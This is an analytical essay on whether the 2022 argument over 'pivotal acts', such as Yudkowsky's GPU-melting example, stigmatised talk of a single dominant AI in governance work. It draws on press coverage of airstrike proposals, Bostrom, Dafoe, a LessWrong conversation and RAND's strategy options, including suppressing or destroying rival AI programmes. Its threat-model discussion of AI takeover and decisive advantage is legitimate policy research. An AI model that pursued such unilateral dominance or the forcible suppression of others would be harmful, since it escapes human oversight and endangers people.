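- DatacenterDynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* led with the most violent sentence in the essay, though the trade publication also quoted the lines about multinational agreements around it.
- Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* did much the same. The headline is harsh but not far from what Yudkowsky wrote, since he ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. The report said that he was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the likelihood that his own remedy would start a nuclear war.
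- Pirate Wires' *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* went furthest. After quoting the airstrike line, its writer turned to people who call abortion murder, and said he had only ever believed the ones who planted pipe bombs at clinics.

The comparison in Pirate Wires treats both an air force enforcing a treaty and a private bomber as cases of a person acting on a sincere belief. Yudkowsky's distinction between lawful and unlawful force directly answers it. The writer still reasonably asked why people who expect everyone to die don't behave more desperately. One answer is that a private attack on a data centre would barely delay AI and would ruin the chances of the treaty that might stop it.

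Some of Yudkowsky's sympathisers worried that his supporters would blur the same distinction. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a discussion of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant backed the policy but warned that support for treaties "with teeth" didn't make it "open season" on other ideas that sounded equally extreme. Another objected that the essay went well beyond treaties with teeth, because Yudkowsky would attack countries that had never agreed to anything. Both were right, since enforcement by states is different from violence by individuals, and a country that never signed the treaty has not consented to it.

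The words that spread were "airstrike" and "datacenter". Discussion of the molecular machines seems to have stayed mostly on the forums where Yudkowsky had written about them. His opponents confused the treaty with private bombing or a nuclear first strike much more readily than with a laboratory's secret act, which many of them had probably never heard of.

### The 2025 book and after

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restarted the argument in 2025. The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, said Yudkowsky and Soares wanted nuclear powers to track AI research closely and "strike militarily any country engaging in such practices". This wording makes military strikes, which the book proposes as a last resort against forbidden data centres, sound like the normal response to research. The reviewer's political objections were better. He doubted that the great powers would trust each other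 to keep their commitments, or that China would accept an American attack on North Korea over AI research, and he thought the plan had a huge chance of starting a nuclear war.

Transformer's *Book Review* criticised the authors for describing their policies "in the most shocking way possible". The reviewer pointed out that all international agreements rest implicitly on the threat of military force, so there was no need to keep talking about bombing data centres. Yudkowsky had started from the same premise in March 2023 and concluded that an honest writer must mention the bombing. Which of them is right may depend on the audience. A government that might build a forbidden data centre needs to know exactly what will happen if it does. Voters deciding whether they want a treaty need to know that it could lead to war, but that doesn't need to be the most vivid thing in the book.

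Candour can also spread a writer's mistakes. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* noted that Alexander and another prominent blogger recommended the book to general readers although they were less certain than its authors about the main premise. The reviewer resisted what they saw as a common temptation in AI safety to welcome anything that drew attention to the danger, because "Details matter." Slightly different stories about how AI might take over lead to very different research and policies. The reviewer also called the book's proposals for monitoring chips "draconian".

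By then the press had a fixed image of Yudkowsky. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, reported that the New York Times had named him "AI's prophet of doom". Its own piece on the book opened with a quote from a 2022 post in which he declared survival "unattainable". He had written that post for people who already knew his work, but three years later Lawfare was using it to introduce him to lawyers and policy specialists. Anyone who writes for colleagues on a public forum takes the same risk, and the passages about melting GPUs are just as easy to find.

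Mainstream politics had moved some way towards Yudkowsky's treaty by 2026, when Borelli, a conservative, suggested "speed limits" on AI development. It is hard to say how much frank language contributed to this shift. Borelli based his argument on recent incidents, so the behaviour of AI systems probably did more to change his mind than anybody's choice of words.

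## Whether the dispute made talk of a single dominant AI costly in policy work

Researchers who advise governments on AI need officials to listen to them. If officials associate the whole field with plans to melt the world's GPUs, they may turn away researchers who never supported such a plan. A stronger form of this worry is that the 2022 dispute made it risky for these researchers to discuss a single dominant AI actor at all, whether they spoke of a singleton, a decisive strategic advantage or a pivotal act.

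The main critics of pivotal acts didn't claim that talk of a single dominant AI harmed policy work. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch was concerned with how a lab's plans would affect other labs, armed forces and its own staff. Christiano called such plans "toxic" without saying who would suffer. The closest anyone came to the claim in 2022 was a commenter who predicted that if many people in AI safety advocated a pivotal act, decision-makers would cooperate less with everyone in the field.

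Three things have to hold for the claim to be true:

1. Officials and their advisers heard of the dispute, or researchers had good reason to expect that they would.
2. Governance researchers changed their language because of it.
3. Other causes don't explain the change equally well.

The evidence on these points consists of published documents, anecdotes and predictions. None of it measures how many meetings, jobs or votes anyone lost, so some small harm to policy work could have gone unrecorded.

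### How researchers wrote about dominance before 2022

Bostrom's idea of a singleton covered much more than a company with an unbeatable AI. It included a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligence that nobody could thwart. Even a moral code could be a singleton if everyone had reason to adopt it and it produced coordinated behaviour across the world. Bostrom grouped these together because they could all solve global coordination problems, such as dangerous arms races. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind.

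He also warned that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad," because there would be no other states to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. He added that creating one by force could be costly and risky while other powers could still resist. Part of the case against pivotal acts therefore appears in the note that introduced the term "singleton", some sixteen years before the dispute.

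In the same note, Bostrom wrote that a singleton could plausibly arise if one agency gained a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology and used it to stop others from catching up. He devoted a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to "decisive strategic advantage".

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) brought the idea into policy research. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then led the Centre for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford, wrote this research agenda for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists concerned about extreme risks. He asked them to imagine that, in a year's time, a leading AI lab concludes that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy within 6 to 24 months. He wanted researchers to plan how such a lab could use those abilities to benefit the world. Yudkowsky later described a very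 similar situation.

Dafoe treated decisive strategic advantage as the extreme case of a more ordinary problem, that some technologies reward whoever gets them first. When he discussed how to end an AI race, he listed four kinds of international body, each stronger than the last:

- an agency that sets safety standards
- one that also checks whether countries comply, and authorises sanctions against those that don't
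- one strong enough to enforce the rules itself
- one that develops the dangerous technology itself and has a monopoly on it

Dafoe then asked whether one or several of the competitors could "engage in unilateral 'stabilization' of the world, without risking catastrophe". Yudkowsky's pivotal act is one answer to that question. Dafoe also referred readers to a later discussion of what a "world hegemon" should be like, where he wrote that safety might require central control of AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down. He thought that several cooperating powers might manage this, but that it might take a "concentration of power and authority".

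Dafoe posed these as questions, and he put totalitarianism first among the four sources of catastrophe he wanted people to study. But he asked them openly, in a document he expected policymakers to read. He also thanked Yudkowsky and Soares, among dozens of others, for comments, conversations and related work. So in 2018 a governance researcher could write about world domination by AI and acknowledge MIRI's help without apparent embarrassment.

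One way to look for a change is to compare Dafoe's agenda with papers written after June 2022. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 proposal by Markus Anderljung and others for governing the most capable models, is an obvious candidate, but its subject is setting standards for AI companies and making sure they comply, which doesn't require a term for a world order with one ruler. Matthijs Maas's 2023 survey of concepts in AI governance can show that researchers use a term somewhere, but not whether they would use it when speaking to a minister.

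A fair comparison would follow the same authors, writing for the same kind of reader, before and after the dispute. It would also track words such as "superintelligence" and "takeoff", which the dispute gave nobody a special reason to avoid. If "decisive strategic advantage" became rarer while those words did not, that would suggest a problem specific to the idea of dominance. If they all became rarer together, the authors had probably just turned to more immediate, practical topics.

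### What officials could have heard

The argument over pivotal acts took place mainly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The page for *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* lists about thirty later posts and comments that link to it, the most recent from September 2025. In the title of one, a list of priorities for May 2023, Critch calls for more empathy, more unification of concerns and "less vilification of OpenAI". People in the field evidently kept returning to the argument for three years, but the page lists only links from the two forums, so it can't show whether anyone in government did.

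Officials heard of Yudkowsky through the White House briefing in March 2023 and that spring's headlines about airstrikes. But both came from his TIME essay, not from the argument over what a lab with an aligned AGI should do.

Lawfare opened its article on Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book with a line from one of his 2022 forum posts. Although that post was not the one with the passage about burning GPUs, the quotation is the best sign that the dispute itself could reach policy readers. Researchers had some reason to worry that officials would one day find the GPU passage too.

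The evidence for the first requirement is therefore weak. Officials could easily have heard that a prominent figure in AI safety held extreme views, and the passages about GPUs were public. But none of these examples involves an official who had heard of the argument over pivotal acts, let alone one who treated a researcher differently because of it.

### What policy workers said about their own caution

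*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), a written conversation on LessWrong, is the most detailed first-hand account of how people in this field managed their reputations. Both participants knew the field's different parts well. Oliver Habryka (habryka) runs LessWrong, and OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company, for about half a year before moving to Washington. Conjecture had just accused many people in AI alignment of lying about how worried they were, and the two participants discussed whether that was fair.

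OliviaJ had once largely agreed with Conjecture, but became more sympathetic to policy workers after moving. She had heard second-hand of at least one person whose Congressional office took them less seriously after they mentioned extinction. Other staffers told her that the subject would be poorly received, though they gave no specific evidence. This didn't change her mind much, since she had already expected most people to find the idea weird.

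Her own difficulty was mostly that it takes a long time to explain how an AI might take over the world, and many steps separate that danger from the policy she was recommending. She was therefore tempted to mention extinction briefly and then concentrate on whatever true points were easiest to connect to the policy. These were usually misuse by foreign adversaries or terrorists, or AI's growing ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

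Someone who makes this choice will rarely say "singleton" to a Congressional aide, even if no one has ever objected to the word. "Decisive strategic advantage" is easier to understand, but using it still means asking the listener to accept several claims about future AI before discussing a bill.

OliviaJ thought that policy workers' usual phrases about balancing innovation and safety didn't sound like they came from people who thought everyone might die. She thought officials who heard them might mention catastrophic risk in a press release without taking it seriously enough to do anything difficult. But she also knew that sounding grave could get someone "laughed out of rooms".

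Both participants also described people hiding their connections. A few times, governance workers outside Washington told OliviaJ that they would play down their friendship with her if asked how they knew each other, and wanted her to do the same. Habryka had heard from several effective altruists in Washington that people there recruited each other for important policy posts, asked each other to keep quiet about how close they were, and punished those who talked openly about it. He could accept that people didn't want to explain extinction to every stranger, but not that they asked others to conceal who they knew.

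He also mentioned Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. By habryka's account, a senator who had already brought up "apocalyptic risks from AI" asked Matheny how likely they were and how soon they might come, and Matheny answered, "I don't know." Habryka took this for deliberate vagueness, but experts disagree widely about both questions, so the answer could equally have been honest.

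The stigma they described was attached mainly to effective altruism. When habryka asked what people held against the movement, OliviaJ listed five complaints:

- Its strange beliefs lead to corruption, as in the case of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.
- Its members have conflicts of interest because of their ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.
- They belong to an elite that is out of touch.
- They serve the selfish interests of billionaires.
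- They are weird optimists about technology who care about the distant future and not about people.

She thought the complaints were partly fair, and habryka broadly agreed. Her list doesn't include pivotal acts, GPUs or singletons, and neither she nor habryka mentions them in the conversation. Habryka must have known about the subject, since most of the dispute took place on his website.

They also did not treat Yudkowsky as someone policy workers should avoid. They considered publishing a frank account of effective altruists' influence in Washington, ideally under a well-known name. Habryka said Yudkowsky was "great at moving Overton windows" but not interested enough in the social details, and OliviaJ said he was her current first choice if he would take those on. People who believed that his GPU example had damaged their field's relations with government would be very unlikely to have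 suggested him.

This is only one conversation, between two people who both favoured more openness. They were arguing about honesty, so they had no particular reason to bring up an old quarrel over AGI strategy. But they spent much of the conversation listing what made policy workers uncomfortable, and if the dispute had been a major embarrassment the previous year, it would probably have come up.

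The timing is a more serious problem for the claim. Habryka said that for about five years, governance people had usually been the loudest in telling others to talk less about extinction in public, stay out of the media and avoid approaching important people. They feared that the community would "look like clowns" and spoil its chances later. The conversation took place in 2023, so this caution dates back to about 2018, the year Dafoe published his agenda. If habryka remembered correctly, it was well established before anyone argued about pivotal acts in public, so the dispute can't have started it.

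After the dispute, people in the field became more outspoken. In the first half of 2023, they published the open letter calling for a pause, Yudkowsky's TIME essay, an article by the investor Ian Hogarth and the Center for AI Safety's short statement on extinction. Habryka thought this had finally moved policy. These texts were about the danger of AI, so a researcher could have become more open about extinction while growing more guarded about who should control AGI. But nobody in this testimony reports doing so or cites the 2022 dispute as a reason for choosing different words, so the second requirement is unsupported.

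### Other reasons to keep quiet

Even if a count of governance papers showed that the term "decisive strategic advantage" became rare after June 2022, it would be hard to attribute the change to the dispute, because several other things happened soon afterwards and some reasons for avoiding the subject were older.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Habryka said the collapse completely changed his view of secrecy in the movement, because the public now had a very good reason to want to know its members' connections. Bankman-Fried had also lobbied effectively for a cryptocurrency bill that habryka thought would have served FTX. Habryka noticed some differences, but said he couldn't tell Bankman-Fried's methods from those other effective altruists were using in Washington.

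This explains much of the concealment in the conversation without reference to pivotal acts. It also made an existing suspicion worse. A movement that has just produced an enormous fraud will have trouble persuading officials that a few of its members could be trusted with decisive power, even if it never mentions pivotal acts.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of the same month. It raised immediate questions for officials about cheating, jobs and disinformation, so researchers spent more time on what governments should do about existing companies. Habryka said he was torn between two accounts of the new openness in 2023. In one, people could have spoken out at least a year sooner, perhaps even in 2015, when Bill Gates and Elon Musk were already taking the danger seriously. In the other, officials would have laughed at anyone who tried before ChatGPT and GPT-4. OliviaJ leaned towards the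 second.

The TIME essay makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the dispute. A researcher who stopped quoting Yudkowsky in April 2023 was more likely reacting to the essay's mention of airstrikes than to the earlier talk of destroying GPUs. Habryka counted the essay among the things that had helped, so it may have made extinction easier to discuss while making Yudkowsky riskier to cite.

Some researchers had also stopped expecting a single lab to dominate, or had never expected it. In his agenda, Dafoe names Christiano, Grace and others as sceptics about sudden, concentrated progress, and says most mainstream views implicitly shared their scepticism. By 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all selling models of roughly similar ability. Someone who saw that market and expected gradual progress would write about rules for a whole industry simply because they thought the industry was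 what mattered.

Other researchers had no policy to propose. In a later discussion of the conversation, one participant recalled being pessimistic about policy work from about 2018 to 2021, mainly because no known policy seemed likely to help. A researcher without a proposal gains little from telling an official that one actor may come to control the world.

Dafoe warned in 2018 that governments might start a massively funded AI race if they merely believed that AI would bring great military power. Anyone who accepted this and thought a decisive advantage was possible had an even better reason not to tell a defence ministry so. OliviaJ disliked it when people asked others to avoid the media for fear of spoiling the field's reputation, but leaned towards approving of silence when the fear was that governments would speed up AI.

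A simple calculation shows how much these alternatives matter. Suppose someone begins with a 20% belief that the dispute made governance researchers avoid the language of dominance, then learns that a particular researcher used it in 2018 but not in 2023. If the dispute had that effect, the chance of seeing this is, say, 90%. If it didn't, the chance depends on everything else that might have led the researcher to drop the term. Call it *r*. The belief should then become

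0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × *r*)

The belief rises to about 69% if other causes were rare and *r* is 10%, but only to about 27% if they were common and *r* is 60%. These figures are invented, but the higher value of *r* is much more realistic because FTX, ChatGPT, the TIME essay, similar labs and the fear of a race are all possible other causes. The third requirement is unsupported, and the timing of the caution counts against it.

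OliviaJ also gave a rough idea of how much harm any stigma was doing. Politico had run articles on effective altruists' influence in Washington, and both she and habryka were glad of them. She thought one benefit was that governance workers could now see how much public knowledge of their affiliations hampered their work, and her impression so far, in 2023, was "very little". The harm may have grown soon afterwards, when OpenAI's board, some of whose members had ties to effective altruism, briefly removed Sam Altman. But if exposing the connections did little harm, an argument on a forum is unlikely to have done much more.

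### Decisive advantage as a national security question

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series on superintelligence, Aschenbrenner argued that whoever leads will have "a decisive military advantage" and that the United States must win. He thought a healthy lead would give democratic countries room for error in a very dangerous period, and that only American leadership could realistically produce a system for keeping superintelligence from spreading. His argument has the same structure as the one for a pivotal act, except that he assigned the task to an alliance led by a government.

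A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues built their plan for deterrence around the same prospect. One of those colleagues was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, so the subject was not confined to the fringe.

RAND had begun working on these questions well before that. According to its *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND started an initiative in December 2023, eighteen months after the dispute, to study how the US government should respond if AGI emerged. It included technologists, diplomats, economists and philosophers, among others. RAND was studying AGI under its own name, whatever habryka thought of its head's answer to the senator.

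Not all of RAND's researchers welcome the prospect of dominance. In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller warned in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* against an all-out race among states that expect the first to reach AGI to gain an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". They drew on developments that had stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry, and proposed making the AI industry and the systems around it more resilient. Dafoe had given a similar warning in 2018, and RAND's researchers were now addressing it to policymakers directly.

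RAND went further that September with a long paper on how the United States could secure an advantage on the way to superintelligence. Jack Clark, who has a stake in the subject as a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper and quoted it at length in his newsletter (Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*). One of the paper's five major uncertainties is whether a decisive strategic advantage is achievable. If it is, and the United States judges that it can stay dominant, "a unilateral strategy may be sensible." If it isn't, no single actor can use AI to "dictate global terms". Christiano had objected in nearly the same words to a lab that could "dictate a new world order".

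The paper describes seven possible strategies, four of which closely resemble ideas from the 2022 dispute.

| Strategy in RAND's paper | What the United States would do | Closest idea in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead the development of AI and suppress other projects | The first group with a safe AGI stops all the others |
| Co-Development | Lead a consortium, including China, that builds safe superintelligence under shared governance | A multinational project, or Critch's pivotal process |
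| Moratorium | Seek a worldwide halt above set thresholds, with verification | The complete halt that Yudkowsky thought would work but didn't expect |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work, and prevent or if necessary destroy foreign programmes | Destroying other people's hardware |

The other three are to accelerate and trust markets to produce safety, to prepare society through voluntary commitments and better defences, and, if everything else fails, to build hardened settlements where some people might survive.

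RAND doesn't recommend Dominance. It advises spending money now to keep several options open, because nobody knows which will make sense. That means developing ways to verify agreements, monitoring the most advanced AI at home and abroad, and preparing plans for a crisis. Clark thought actual American policy came closest to acceleration, and compared it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

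Even so, the paper is strong evidence against a lasting taboo. RAND, a respected organisation that works for the US government, published a list of options that includes suppressing everyone else's AI and destroying foreign programmes. The paper also uses Bostrom's term for the advantage that might make such suppression possible. If the 2022 dispute had made the subject taboo in policy circles, RAND would have had good reason to use different language.

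The evidence against a taboo that lasted only a year or two is weaker. AI improved enormously between 2022 and 2026, and officials may have become willing to hear about dominance only once it looked possible. RAND's standing also gives its analysts protection that a young researcher with ties to effective altruism can't count on. Such a researcher might have avoided the subject in 2022 for fear of sounding like Yudkowsky and might still avoid it today, while RAND analysts discuss it freely.

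### The idea, the private actor or the speaker

In Yudkowsky's GPU example, the power would belong to whoever first had an aligned AGI, most likely a small team at a company. The national security papers by Aschenbrenner and RAND are about the United States and its rivals. This difference fits the possibility that people in government will discuss dominance by a state but recoil from the same power in private hands.

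Officials already expect states to use force, and a strategist who proposes an American advantage doesn't have to explain who authorised it. Christiano's objection also applies most strongly to a company. A plan in which the adviser's own friends take control seems hard to present to an official. Researchers still study private power, though. Davidson's work on AI-enabled coups treats it as a threat that governments should prevent, so an official can listen without seeming to approve of it.

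But these papers would focus on states even if nobody minded private power. RAND's paper is about American strategy, so its options are things the United States could do. Its focus on states is therefore weak evidence of what its authors would be embarrassed to write.

There is better evidence that particular speakers were stigmatized. Policy workers asked friends to hide their connections to effective altruism, and the press introduced Yudkowsky as a prophet of doom. In habryka's and OliviaJ's accounts, people feared what others would think of their associates, donors and talk of extinction. FTX explains more of this than anything written about GPUs. The 2022 dispute may have added a little to Yudkowsky and MIRI's reputation for extremism, but his remark about an airstrike was more famous and came from an essay he wrote for the general public.

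A taboo on the idea is the least plausible of the three, since policy researchers wrote about decisive advantage before the dispute and still do. "Singleton" may have become less common, but Bostrom's word was always awkward for officials. It covers both a world republic and a tyranny, so a policymaker who hears it can't tell who would rule or how.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Officials would read the same short proposal for stopping dangerous AI projects by force, with two details changed at random. Half the copies would have the US government carry it out, and half a leading AI company. Half would name RAND as the author, and half a nonprofit known for warning about extinction. If the idea itself is taboo, officials would be more hostile to all four versions than to a proposal on a milder subject. If the taboo is on private power, they would be more hostile when the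 company was to act, whoever the author was. If the stigma is on the speakers, they would be more hostile when the nonprofit was the author, whoever was to act.

Including officials from outside the United States would be useful. A strategy called "Dominance" may sound like prudent planning in Washington, but someone in Beijing, Brussels or Delhi would read that another country is considering whether to suppress their AI industry. The government version might alarm them almost as much as the GPU example, and an American researcher who used RAND's vocabulary abroad could still suffer for it.
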